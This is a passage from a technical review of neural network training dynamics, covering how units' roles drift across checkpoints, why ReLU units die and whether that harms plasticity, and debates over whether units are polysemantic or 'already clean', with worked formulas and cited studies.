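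| Facts and associations, OLMo-7B | Effect on the answer, top 1% | Tens of thousands of steps | At most 19% | 1% |
| Verb agreement, pythia-1b | Half the measured effect, 41 units | 93,000 steps | 71% | Below 0.1% |
| Universal units, GPT-2 Small | Match in another seed, about 5% | 100,000 steps | Over 80% | About 5% |

The agreement set is much smaller than the others, at 0.03% of the model's units. A code construct in OpenCoder could have a similar core of 30 permanent units, and the turnover among its 7,373 carriers would be almost the same as without that core. Wilam's stricter cut-offs do not rule this out, because the smallest sets he tested still had 744 units. He found only a slight tendency for the strongest responders to keep their order better than the weaker ones.

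Set size can't be the whole explanation, though, since the fact neurons were also a fairly small group and had the highest turnover. The fact prompts cover twelve unrelated kinds of relation, so the top 1% mixes units for many tasks. The agreement prompts all test one grammatical rule, and a set for a single rule may be easier to measure reliably.

For now, the most plausible reading is that a few important units can keep their roles while the much larger group around them continues to change, but nobody has yet shown both in the same network. The natural test would be to apply both methods to one model, for example by ranking OpenCoder's units by their effect on the colon after a for loop and following the top 30.

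### Random movement that leaves the loss unchanged

Why would any unit change once the loss has stopped falling? Pashakhanloo and Koulakov worked out one possible answer for a two-layer linear network. It has incoming weights U and outgoing weights W, computes WUx, and learns to reproduce its input x. The hidden layer can be rotated without changing the output, since

(WQ)(Q⁻¹U) = WU

for any rotation Q. Suppose that the inputs are two numbers, a and b, and that one hidden unit carries each. After a quarter turn, the first unit carries b and the second carries a, one of them with its sign flipped. If the outgoing weights have turned as well, the output is the same as before, although the units have exchanged roles.

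The weights in this network never stop changing during training, because each example pulls them in a slightly different direction. Later gradients counteract changes that increase the average loss, but nothing counteracts changes that leave it the same, so the weights drift randomly in those directions. To a first approximation, the spread per step is proportional to the cube of the learning rate. The theory also predicts slower drift for frequent inputs, as in the recordings of responses to odours.

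A transformer does not have the same freedom, because the nonlinearity rules out rotating an MLP's hidden units. Among the harmless changes described in the first section, reordering units is a jump rather than a continuous path, and rescaling a unit's weights can't alter the carrier sets because it leaves the unit's standardised response unchanged. This kind of drift can occur in a language model only if there are other paths along which the loss stays nearly the same.

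OpenCoder's record fits the theory only in part. Turnover slowed while the learning rate was constant, whereas it would have continued at a steady pace if noise alone moved the weights freely. The theory also predicts that carriers of common constructs change more slowly than carriers of rare ones. There was no sign of this, as the median rank correlation between a construct's frequency and the share of carriers it kept was −0.07 over 19 early checkpoints. Wilam counts that prediction as refuted, but he estimated the frequencies from public Python files because OpenCoder's training data is not available, and errors in the estimates would hide a weak relation.

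He also compared the movement of the weights in layer 12 with that of a free random walk. With a learning rate of η, an optimiser like Adam moves each weight by about η per step. If the directions were independent, the distance after D steps would be about

η√D

which is 0.047 for η = 0.0003 and 25,000 steps. The measured distance over 20,000–30,000 steps was 65% of the free-walk value early in training and 30% late. Successive steps thus increasingly cancelled out, as though the weights were confined to a shrinking region. Meanwhile the overall size of these weights grew by 81–89%, so relative to their size the weights moved only about a quarter as far as at the start. This alone could slow the turnover of carriers, whatever moves the weights.

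### Other possible causes

New learning might displace old carriers by giving them other roles. The share of OpenCoder's units in no carrier set fell from 23% at the first checkpoint to 11% by the end because the sets spread out more evenly, not because the constructs needed more units. Each of the 169 sets always contains 7,373 units, so the average unit belongs to 8.5 sets throughout training. The fall is therefore not evidence of growing competition for units.

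More direct tests give weak support for displacement. Constructs whose competitors' sets grew more lost slightly more carriers, but the correlation was only 0.09. Competition should also have made units in many sets the least stable, but they were the most stable. These tests cover only the 169 constructs, though. A unit could leave the for-loop set because it had begun to respond to something in another programming language, and the study had no prompts that would show this.

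Wilam finds most support for the idea that many different sets of units can do the same job and training moves among them. This would explain why the loss at the forced positions stays flat, why removing the old carriers does less damage than removing the current ones, and why units return to a set. It also fits the Pythia run that replaced its agreement units without losing agreement. Equivalent sets would explain why the change does no harm, but something else, like gradient noise or new learning, would still have to drive it. The idea is also hard to refute, because it would fit almost any rate of turnover as long as behaviour stayed the same.

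Weight decay is another candidate, since it shrinks weights even when their gradient is zero. For decay strength λ, a weight with no gradient falls to half its size after about

ln 2 / (ηλ) steps

Wilam considers this effect small at the software's default setting. With λ = 0.01 and OpenCoder's learning rate, halving would take about 231,000 steps, or nearly half the run. But the release does not state the value used, and language models are often trained with λ = 0.1, for which halving would take only 23,000 steps. The growth of the weights shows that decay did not dominate, but it could still weaken units that the data no longer supports. In Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's network, drift even depends on weight decay, because without it the network would reproduce every input exactly and the gradients would vanish. (A further proposal, that units branch out to related concepts, comes up in a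 later section.)

### An experiment to separate the causes

We can't separate noise from new learning in OpenCoder's main run, because the learning rate was constant while the amount left to learn shrank. On the side branch with a falling learning rate, carriers changed more slowly for all 169 constructs, but the training data changed at the same time.

Wilam proposes training one model twice on the same corpus, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one, and saving checkpoints from before the carriers first form. If noise drives the turnover, it should slow as the learning rate falls, even when the runs are compared at the same loss. If new learning drives it, turnover should follow what each run is learning at the time. The runs have to be matched by loss as well as by step because the learning rate also affects how fast a model learns. Repeating both runs without weight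 decay would test whether weight decay is a cause too.

Starting both runs from an existing checkpoint, say at 84 billion tokens, would use less compute. It would miss how the carriers form but still cover most of the period in which behaviour is flat.

### Units at equilibrium in image networks

Some work on image networks is based on the expectation that many units finish learning before the network does. Bragagnolo and colleagues (2022) compare a unit's outputs on a fixed validation set from one epoch to the next. When the similarity between successive epochs stops changing, they treat the unit as at equilibrium and stop updating its weights, which saves part of the backward pass. They resume the updates if the similarity starts to change again. They report accuracy close to that of ordinary training.

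This is compatible with the results for OpenCoder because the criterion is different. A unit whose outputs change by the same small amount in every epoch has a constant similarity between successive epochs, so it can count as being at equilibrium, but over many epochs it could still leave a carrier set. Image networks are also usually trained with a falling learning rate, which makes all units change less towards the end of training.

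The same idea could help explain drift in language models. Researchers could freeze the units that carry a construct at 84 billion tokens and continue training the rest of the model. If the loss fell as far as in an ordinary run, the later turnover among those units was unnecessary. A higher loss would suggest that at least some of the turnover was useful learning, such as the gradual convergence of the two "for" tokens.

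## Why do some units stop responding, and does it harm learning?

A dead unit outputs zero on every input tested. A dormant unit still responds, but very weakly compared with the rest of its layer. Both contribute little or nothing, unlike the units in the previous section, which stay active but change roles. Researchers count dead and dormant units mainly because they suspect that these units reduce a network's plasticity, its ability to keep learning from new data. Loss of plasticity differs from forgetting, since a network may still do well on old tasks but learn new ones more slowly than before.

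### The dormancy score

The usual score comes from *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which Sokar and colleagues published in 2023. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, adapt it to language models by averaging over token positions as well as texts. If āᵢ is the mean absolute activation of unit i, and its layer has N units, the score is

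sᵢ = āᵢ / ((1/N) Σₖ āₖ)

and the unit is dormant if sᵢ is no higher than a chosen threshold.

Suppose a layer has four units with means of 2.0, 1.0, 0.98 and 0.02. The layer average is 1.0, so the scores equal the means. The last unit scores 0.02, so it is dormant at a threshold of 0.1 but not at 0.01, the threshold that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues use. It isn't dead, because a unit with a mean above zero must respond to some input.

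Because the score is relative, a unit can become dormant without changing. If the first unit's mean rises from 2.0 to 198, the layer average becomes 50, and the scores of the second and third units drop to about 0.02. A unit can also count as dormant if it responds strongly but rarely. One that outputs 5 on one token in a thousand and zero otherwise has a mean of 0.005, so its score is only 0.005 in a layer with an average of 1, although it may be a good detector of a rare word.

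The score also ignores outgoing weights, so rescaling a ReLU unit's weights, as in the first section, changes its score but not the network's output. Dohare and colleagues use a utility score that avoids this. *Load Balancing Neurons* (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2026) describes it as a running average of the product of the size of a unit's activation and the size of its outgoing weights.

### How a ReLU unit dies

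A single large update can make a unit stop responding. The unit in the first section's worked example has incoming weights (0.5, −0.2), bias 0.1 and a fixed outgoing weight of 1.

1. On the input (3, 1), its sum is 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 = 1.4. The target is 0, so the error is 1.4.
2. The derivatives are 4.2 and 1.4 for the two weights and 1.4 for the bias.
3. With a learning rate of 0.5, the update changes the weights to (−1.6, −0.9) and the bias to −0.6.
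4. If the inputs come from another ReLU layer, they are never negative. The unit's sum therefore can't exceed −0.6 on any input, and its activation is always zero.

From then on the unit has no gradient. Its incoming weights and bias get none because the ReLU is flat below zero, as the first section showed. The derivative for an outgoing weight is the error times the unit's activation, which is also zero. Weight decay doesn't turn the unit back on, because it shrinks the weights and bias without changing their signs. With a learning rate of 0.1, the same update would have led to weights of (0.08, −0.34) and a bias of −0.04. That unit is off for (3, 1) but on for (3, 0), so it can still learn.

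When inputs can be positive or negative, a dead unit may start responding again if earlier layers change or new data arrive, but its own gradient does not contribute to this recovery.

Units with a smooth activation function rarely die in this strict sense. GELU, a common choice in language models, has a slope of about −0.08 at a sum of −1 and about −0.000007 at −5. A unit therefore still learns when its sum is moderately negative, but for practical purposes it stops learning when the sum is strongly negative.

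### The case for resetting silent units

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, for instance from the score in a video game. As it improves, it meets new situations and its training targets shift, so the network must keep relearning. Sokar and colleagues found that dormant units built up in such agents during training, and that resetting them helped the agents keep learning. Their method, ReDo, periodically gives dormant units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so that the reset units don't affect the output at first.

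In 2024, Dohare and colleagues reported the same kind of decline outside reinforcement learning, in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. In one benchmark, continual ImageNet, a network learns a long series of tasks, each of which is to tell apart two randomly chosen classes of photograph. The tasks are about equally hard, so falling accuracy means the network is learning less well. Another benchmark adds classes from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, until the network has to distinguish all 100. This gets harder with every step, so they compared the network with one trained from scratch on the same classes. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly resets units with low utility.

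When Robine and colleagues ran continual ImageNet, accuracy fell quickly under ordinary training, and most units almost stopped firing. Continual backpropagation largely prevented both. These results suggest that silent units are lost capacity and that recovering them restores plasticity.

But resetting a dead unit has the same effect as deleting it and adding a new one. If learning improves after a reset, this shows that new units help, which they might do even if the dead ones did not contribute to the slowdown.

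Resets also don't always work. On class-incremental CIFAR-100, training with ReDo produced more dormant units than ordinary training (62.3% versus 50.0% at the end) and lower accuracy. Continual backpropagation roughly matched networks trained from scratch in Robine and colleagues' runs, but Prakash, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that it failed to preserve plasticity on their version of this benchmark.

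Other ways of reducing dormancy also leave the question of cause open. In *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Todorov, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025) trained agents on several tasks at once while removing small weights. The agents had fewer dormant units and often scored higher, but the researchers treat dormancy as an indicator of plasticity and make no causal claim.

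### Why units die in the layer after a fixed encoder

A reset changes a unit's weights but not its inputs, so the new unit may die for the same reason as the old one. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) examines the cause in agents that play Atari games. Three untrained layers with random weights turn each screen into 3,136 numbers, and a layer of 64 ReLU units learns from them. Because the first three layers stay fixed, an experimenter can measure and alter the ReLU layer's inputs before training starts.

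The main quantity is the offset,

offset = ‖mean input‖ / √(sum of the input variances)

which is large when the inputs form a tight group far from zero. Take a unit with random weights and no bias. If the inputs vary in many directions, the offset is roughly the typical distance between the unit's average sum and zero, in multiples of the sum's own spread. The median offset for Pong, whose screen is mostly a bright, unchanging background, was 27.54. At that value, only about 9% of random units have an average sum within three spreads of zero. The rest are on for practically every screen or off for practically every screen, in equal numbers. At 0.904, the offset Norton measured inside the language model GPT-2, over 99% of random units fall within three spreads.

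The size of the training steps seems to matter too. Adam changes each weight by at most about the learning rate, but changes that push a unit's sum in the same direction add up. At Norton's learning rate of 0.00025 and with all inputs equal to 1, one step could move the sum by 0.78 in a unit with 3,136 inputs and by 0.016 in a unit with 64. In agents playing Breakout, the layer with 3,136 inputs per unit lost a median of 75% of its units, and the next layer, with 64 inputs per unit, lost 27%. Norton considers this evidence weaker than the evidence for the offset.

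Subtracting the average screen from every screen lowers the offset without changing the game. The table shows how this and a smaller learning rate affected the agents.

| Change | Live units, of 64 | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average screen subtracted, Pong | From 3–6 to 59–63 | Reached a score of 18 within 5 million steps, compared with not at all in 50 million |
| Average screen subtracted, Breakout | Median from 16 to 27 | No clear improvement |
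| Learning rate of this layer divided by 49, Breakout | From 9–26 to 36–46 | Lower scores |

The other two rows don't fit the explanation that dead units harm learning, although the Pong result seems to support it strongly. Even in Pong, agents with only three to eight live units reached expert play in an earlier study by Norton, after much longer training. A large offset may both kill units and slow learning in those that survive. Reducing it would then increase both the number of live units and the speed of learning, without the extra live units causing the improvement. The smaller learning rate isn't a clean test either, because it may slow learning by itself.

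The experiments have other weaknesses. Most comparisons use one run per encoder and setting, and three runs of the same Breakout encoder differed by up to seven live units. In the agents, changing the offset also changed the overall size of the inputs. Norton didn't silence the units counted as alive in the Pong agents to test whether the agents depended on them.

### Language models that lose plasticity

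Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for the same problem in small language models with 5 to 314 million weights, not counting those that convert between tokens and vectors. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens per language, and repeated the cycle many times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and recorded how quickly the copy's loss fell.

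All the models eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest and after the seventh in the model with 83 million weights. For a model with P weights, the estimated number of languages in the sequence before the decline begins is

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

so doubling the size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion weights, the formula gives 360 languages, or 1.8 trillion tokens, though this goes well beyond the sizes tested. Three small models also lost plasticity when trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt switches aren't necessary. Outdated optimiser state can't explain the decline in the cycled models either, because the researchers reset the optimiser before each language.

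Of the three models whose units are discussed in detail, the one with 12 million weights lost the most plasticity. Its learning kept getting worse after the fifth cycle, even though its share of dormant units didn't rise. A model can therefore keep losing plasticity without more of its units going dormant.

Dormancy could still contribute to the decline in learning in larger models. In the model with 53 million weights, more than 95% of the units in the eighth layer became dormant, as did nearly 80% of those in the tenth layer of the model with 106 million. Such concentration is easy to miss in a percentage for the whole network. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues didn't reset these units, so it's unclear whether the models would have learned better with them active. They also measured activations on Vietnamese text, so a unit that responds only to Japanese characters would count as dormant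 even though it's useful for a language the model has learned. Average weight size and two measures of attention didn't track the decline consistently either.

### Slow learning in networks with active units

Prakash and colleagues offer a rival explanation based on curvature, the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the weights move in a given direction. They analyse a simplified network whose output is linear in its trainable weights. With learning rate η, the share of the error left after K steps along a direction of curvature λ is

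(1 − ηλ)^K

With a learning rate of η = 0.01, less than 1% of the error along a direction with curvature 0.5 remains after 1,000 steps, but 99% remains if the curvature is 0.001. A network can't learn a new task in the available time if most of its error lies in nearly flat directions.

In full networks, curvature was measured at the start of each new task. On continual ImageNet, an ordinary network had many curved directions at task 50 but only a few by task 300, and this drop came before the network failed to learn. Methods that preserved plasticity also preserved curvature.

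Dead units are one of several causes in this account. Slightly changing a dead unit's weights doesn't affect the loss, so the loss is flat in all of those directions. Directions can also become flat when active units duplicate one another, which would explain how a network can lose plasticity without its units dying.

The evidence that curvature itself is the cause is incomplete. Prakash and colleagues designed a penalty to preserve curvature by keeping the layers' activations varied. It maintained plasticity on all four of their benchmarks when combined with a penalty on large weights, but on none when used alone. They have no results for language models.

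*SingularClip* (Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand, 2026) describes another mechanism that can impair learning without silent units. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by each layer's weight matrix, and the matrix's singular values determine how much the signal grows or shrinks in each direction. If two of these values are 2 and 0.01, a signal in the second direction reaches the earlier layers 200 times weaker than one in the first.

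Kastner and colleagues found that the imbalance grew during training in most layers of an image network. To test its effect, they started new networks with matrices that had a few singular values of 1 and the rest close to zero. The fewer large values a network had, the longer it took to fit a set of handwritten digits. Periodically forcing singular values into a fixed range outperformed six other methods, including resets, on their five image benchmarks. This is good evidence that imbalance can slow learning, but it doesn't show how much of a given network's lost ability to learn comes from imbalance and how much from dead units.

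### Controlling the firing rate

The dormancy score also misses units that are always on. A ReLU unit that fires on every input passes on its sum unchanged and adds nothing that a linear network couldn't do. It may have the highest activation in its layer, so it will never count as dormant. Robine and colleagues therefore record the firing rate r instead. The information in its on–off state, in bits, is

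H = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r)

which is 1 at a rate of 50% and only about 0.08 at 1% or 99%.

To control the rate, they add a number β to each unit's sum before the ReLU. After each batch, the program raises β by 0.001 if the unit's average firing rate is below the target and lowers it by 0.001 if it is above. This update needs no gradient, so it can revive a dead unit. The unit that died in the example above would need at least 600 batches to start firing again, because its sum never exceeds −0.6.

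On class-incremental CIFAR-100, networks with a target of 50% did better than both networks trained the ordinary way and networks trained from scratch for each set of classes. In reinforcement learning, agents with this control scored highest in four of six Atari games and tied for highest in the other two.

The results on continual ImageNet are less relevant to plasticity because the networks already used normalisation and a penalty on large weights, which had prevented most of the decline. Controlling the firing rate still raised accuracy by 0.99 percentage points, with a gain in all ten task sequences. This shows that firing rates affect accuracy, but it doesn't show that silent units cause loss of plasticity.

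A rate of 50% isn't the best for every unit either. The most accurate networks on continual ImageNet used a form of layer normalisation without learned scales and shifts, and their units' rates were spread between 0% and 100%. Forcing all of these units to 50% lowered accuracy by 0.53 points. Perhaps networks benefit from having some units for common patterns and others for rare ones.

### When the count misleads

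In Prakash and colleagues' CIFAR experiments, the number of dead units fell as training went on, which they attribute to two things other than an improvement in the network. First, the test set grows from 5 classes to 100, so a unit has more chances to fire. If 100 units each responded to a different class, 95 would count as dead at the first task and none at the last, even if no weight had changed. Second, the network's output is restricted to the current classes. Early on, it overfits these few classes, and the number of dead units jumps. Prakash and colleagues therefore compare each count with that of a freshly trained network at the same stage.

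Robine and colleagues found that units gradually became less active on much the same benchmark. The two findings needn't conflict. Adding inputs can only reduce the number of units that are silent on all of them, but it can raise or lower an average activation or firing rate.

*Measure Gradients, Not Activations!* (2025) proposes scoring units by the size of their gradient instead of their activation. According to Norton's summary, the paper argues that activation-based scores become less informative in more complex architectures. A gradient-based score can flag the case mentioned earlier, an active unit whose incoming weights have no gradient because its outgoing weights are all zero.

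However, the score has to use the gradients of the weights, because the silent unit in the first section was stuck even though its activation gradient was large. A small gradient can also mean that a unit has nothing left to learn from the current data, so gradients recorded at the end of one task may be a poor guide to the next. Recording them on the first batches of the new task would be a fairer test. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used activations for their language models, so a gradient-based score might have risen in the model with 12 million weights.

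### Dead units in large language models

Some large language models have many dead units. In 2023, Voita and colleagues reported that more than 70% of the units in some early layers of OPT-66B, an open model with ReLU units, never fired on a large and varied collection of text.

A sample can miss rarely active units. A unit that is silent on a million randomly chosen tokens could still fire on up to about three in every million (at 95% confidence), which would be 6 million times over a training run of 2 trillion tokens.

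The finished weights of OPT also don't show whether these units died in training or were silent from the start. Finding out would require running the same text through the untrained model and the early checkpoints. If the inputs to the untrained layers had an offset near the 0.904 measured in GPT-2, very few random units would start out dead, so most of the dead units would have died during training. But that figure comes from a trained model, and the offset may be different before training.

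Norton's tests with sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2's activations provide the closest evidence on timing. With the offset raised to four and eight times its normal value, training killed most of the units that ended up dead, usually within the first 50 steps. At a higher learning rate and the normal offset, about 41% of units were dead at the end, and subtracting the mean input reduced this to 0.5%. The dead units belonged to the autoencoders, not to GPT-2. If units in a language model die as quickly, a series whose first trained checkpoint comes at step 1,000 would show that they had died, but not when or after which updates.

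## Does a unit's history explain what it responds to?

A unit that stays active can respond to things that seem to have nothing in common. The best-known example is a unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The finished network shows which things share a unit but not why. Researchers have proposed two explanations, which predict different histories for the unit.

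### Unrelated features or related offshoots

Under superposition, features share a unit because they rarely occur together. Suppose city names activate units 1 and 2, and dates activate units 2 and 3. Unit 2 is polysemantic, but a later layer can distinguish the two features by whether unit 1 or unit 3 is also active. Mistakes are likely only when both features are present. If each appears at 1% of token positions, independently of the other, both are present at one position in 10,000. City names could have been paired with recipes just as well, so we can't infer anything about either feature from the pairing. The second feature can join the unit at any point in training and needn't resemble the first.

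Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, rejects this explanation, which he had helped to propose. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and published the essay in October 2026 as a "working hypothesis". In his alternative, recursive generalization, a unit starts by detecting one pattern and adds related patterns, which lead to further ones in turn. One unit detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who sees only the finished unit may think the first and last patterns are unrelated, although each step between them is small.

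The idea goes back to *Multimodal Neurons*, a 2021 paper that Cammarata worked on before he had watched any units grow during training. He reports that the pattern has held everywhere he has looked since. For instance, he retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and watched the least legible units he could find begin responding to neighbouring features, rather than only inferring this growth from the finished weights.

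The "iy" example calls for more caution because anyone guessing the history from the finished unit would probably propose the same order. Its strength therefore depends on the checkpoint evidence for that order. Wilam cites the growth account as an account of vision models.

### What the image networks show

Cammarata now describes the cat-and-car unit as a detector of V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the unit also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases matter more than the new label, which would be worth little if it covered only cats and cars.

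He also withdraws the best-known evidence for superposition in a circuit (a group of units and the connections between them). In 2020, he and Chris Olah described a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog units, from which later units could recover it. He now says that no later unit uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

A stronger argument comes from changing the network. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable units in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, he finds 99–100% of the units in that layer easy to interpret. If a shortage of units had caused the mixtures, the mixtures should have remained. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small ones, a single unit covered many kinds of car,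 while in the large ones, separate units covered specific kinds. Under superposition, small networks should instead combine unrelated things.

This counts against superposition as the main cause in that network, though superposition clearly occurred in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. The result relies on people judging what is easy to interpret, and they may be more generous when they expect to find an answer.

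Examining units one at a time also misses any feature that has no unit of its own, even if every unit is easy to interpret. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers to find curve detectors that were missing among its single units.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion weights, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights.

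A pole is one sign of a unit's activation, positive or negative. Counting the two poles separately makes sense for interpreting a finished model, because they have opposite effects on the output, but it raises the share counted as clean. A unit that responds positively to city names and negatively to dates would count as two clean poles. If 90% of poles were clean, and each was clean independently of the other, both poles would be clean in only 81% of units.

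The share of poles without arbitrary mixtures also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. Cammarata describes a unit for the Titanic that responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When he looked more closely at small samples and counted only strong activations, he put the share nearer 97%. Tools can also make a unit look more mixed than it is. Some of the Titanic unit's responses seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

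In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of the 307,200 units in GPT-2 XL, an older model, interpretable by its most generous measure. According to Hindustan Times, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 units in the same model have one main meaning, with a sampling error of only about four percentage points either way. Since the model hasn't changed, the increase must come from better tools, a different standard or both. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi also warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

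### Objections to "one main job"

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that he considers Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning unit too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. He also worries that it may be possible to explain part of what a unit does but hard to guarantee that the explanation is complete. For example, a unit for pointed objects might do something quite different when another unit is also active.

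The first objection is hard to answer with more examples, because it is easy to find a common theme after seeing them. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* illustrates Cammarata's view with an invented unit that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, which look unrelated but all come from Italy. But a determined reader could find something in common among many random lists of this length. Confirming the label would require showing that the unit also responds to other Italian products and ignores the same kinds of product from elsewhere.

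Cammarata sometimes makes checks like this. One unit in a large language model responded to "pr" but also to URLs in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. When he decoded the URLs, he found words containing "pr". The result is persuasive because he could not have chosen the explanation by looking at the encoded text.

As a control, researchers could mix the strongest inputs of two randomly chosen poles and give these artificial mixtures to the same raters or tools. If the raters found one main job in half of the mixtures, the 90% figure for real poles would be much weaker evidence about the network than if they found one in only 2% of them.

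### How many units one prediction needs

Even if most units have a single meaning, explaining a prediction may require many of them. In November 2026, Curt Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire released the essay's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They kept only the most active units in each layer for each token, set the rest to zero and measured how much the loss rose. In a mixture-of-experts model, keeping only 320 of the 4,096 units in the chosen experts (7.8%) raised the loss by 2.9%. They left the shared expert, which processes every token, untouched.

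In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) took the same 2.9% as a limit and measured how many units 23 open models had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many units, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary (dense) models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

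For the model Goodfire had tested, counting the shared expert raised the share of units kept under the original rule to about 18%. When the group ranked all active units together, keeping 12% was enough to stay within the limit.

None of this directly contradicts the 90% estimate, since a prediction could depend on 286,000 units even if each had a clear meaning. It does weaken the hope that clean units make large models easy to explain. The group has not yet done the labelling study that would test the estimate.

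They also found that units in the experts of mixture-of-experts models looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. In two models, units looked almost as selective when the same tokens were sorted with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items, so much of their selectivity on routed tokens came from the sorting. A unit could therefore seem to specialise during training because the router sent it a narrower range of tokens, even if its own weights hardly changed.

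### Where departing units go in OpenCoder

If units come to respond to constructs related to their original one, a series of checkpoints should show the change. Wilam ran an exploratory test of this in OpenCoder. In the version he tested, a unit's response widens to related constructs while its response to the original one weakens. If so, the unit's scores for related constructs should rise at the same step at which it leaves a carrier set.

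He used three pairs of neighbouring checkpoints from the first 84 billion tokens. For each unit that left a construct's set, he checked whether its score for another construct had risen by more than a matched chance level, and whether the two constructs were related. Increases for constructs of the same grammatical family were no more common than chance. For constructs that share a token, they were rarer than chance after he excluded construct pairs affected by uneven word use in the prompts. Units that left a set were therefore no more likely to move to related constructs than to others.

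This is evidence against one form of recursive generalization, in which a unit stops responding to one construct and starts responding to a related one. It's weaker evidence against the form Cammarata describes, in which a unit keeps its old responses as it adds new ones. A unit that still responded to "iy" after learning "diy" would never leave the set for "iy", so the test would not include it. In all 49 pairs of constructs related by a token, the prompts for both constructs contain that token, which makes it hard to tell a real relation from a response to the shared token. The test would also miss any generalization that happened before the first checkpoint, or that extended to the other languages among the 607 that OpenCoder was trained on.

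Also in the same study, the share of carriers that two constructs have in common fell over training by more than its noise for 11,402 of the 14,196 pairs and rose for only 1,868. If units were generally broadening across Python grammar, we would expect more overlap. But the fall is partly a side effect of the sets spreading more evenly over the units, and the pairs whose overlap rose could include the related constructs. The sets for the two tokens of the for loop, however, did become more alike. This resembles the step from "iy" to "do it yourself", as different text with the same function comes to activate the same units. But it could happen without any single unit broadening, if units that already responded to both tokens replaced units that responded to one.

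A more direct test would start from the inputs that each unit responds to most. Storing the 100 strongest tokens per unit, with their context, at all 35 checkpoints takes only a few gigabytes. Researchers could use a separate language model to measure how similar the tokens that newly enter a unit's list are to the unit's earlier ones. As a baseline, they could make the same measurement for tokens that enter other units' lists at the same step. New tokens should resemble the unit's earlier ones under recursive generalization but not under superposition. The test should exclude tokens that already activated the unit moderately at the earlier checkpoint, because they may enter the list without the unit having learned anything new.

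### Groups of units

Both accounts concern what a single unit means. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) breaks MLP activations down into groups of units that act together. These groups were about as interpretable as sparse autoencoder features on standard benchmarks, and better for steering the model's output. The model also combined groups additively to represent more specific concepts, so the same units contributed to several features.

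For example, one group of units could represent days of the week, and a few additional units could specify Monday or Friday. A unit in the shared group would then take part in seven features while having a single, sensible function. This is another way related things could share a unit, and it doesn't require the unit to have learned them one after another. The unit's history could look uneventful while the model built new features by combining it with other units.

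### How a crosscoder follows a feature

If a feature is spread over several units, following the feature may be better than following the units. A sparse autoencoder can find features at one checkpoint, but one trained separately at the next checkpoint will have its features in a different order, just like the units of two networks with different seeds, so the features have to be matched. A crosscoder avoids this problem because it learns from all the checkpoints at once.

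Let aₜ(x) be a layer's activations on input x at checkpoint t. For each feature i, the crosscoder computes a single activation from all the checkpoints together,

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(Σₜ eᵢₜ · aₜ(x) + bᵢ)

and then rebuilds the activations at each checkpoint from the features, apart from a constant, as

âₜ(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢₜ

The vectors eᵢₜ read the feature and the vectors dᵢₜ write it. Training minimises

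Σₜ ‖aₜ(x) − âₜ(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) Σₜ ‖dᵢₜ‖

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second keeps the number of active features small.

The length of the writing vector dᵢₜ measures how strongly feature i is present at checkpoint t. If the feature has activation 2 on some input, and dᵢₜ has length 0, 0.5 and 1 at three successive checkpoints, the feature contributes vectors of length 0, 1 and 2. It was absent at the first checkpoint and grew afterwards. If dᵢₜ changes direction but keeps the same length, the feature has persisted but is written in different coordinates.

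Each crosscoder feature has one activation per input, shared by all the checkpoints, so what it responds to can't change during training. If a unit responds only to "iy" at first and to "do it yourself" later, the crosscoder has to describe it with two features, one present early and one that appears late. It can date both features, but it can't show one turning into the other.

### Features across checkpoints

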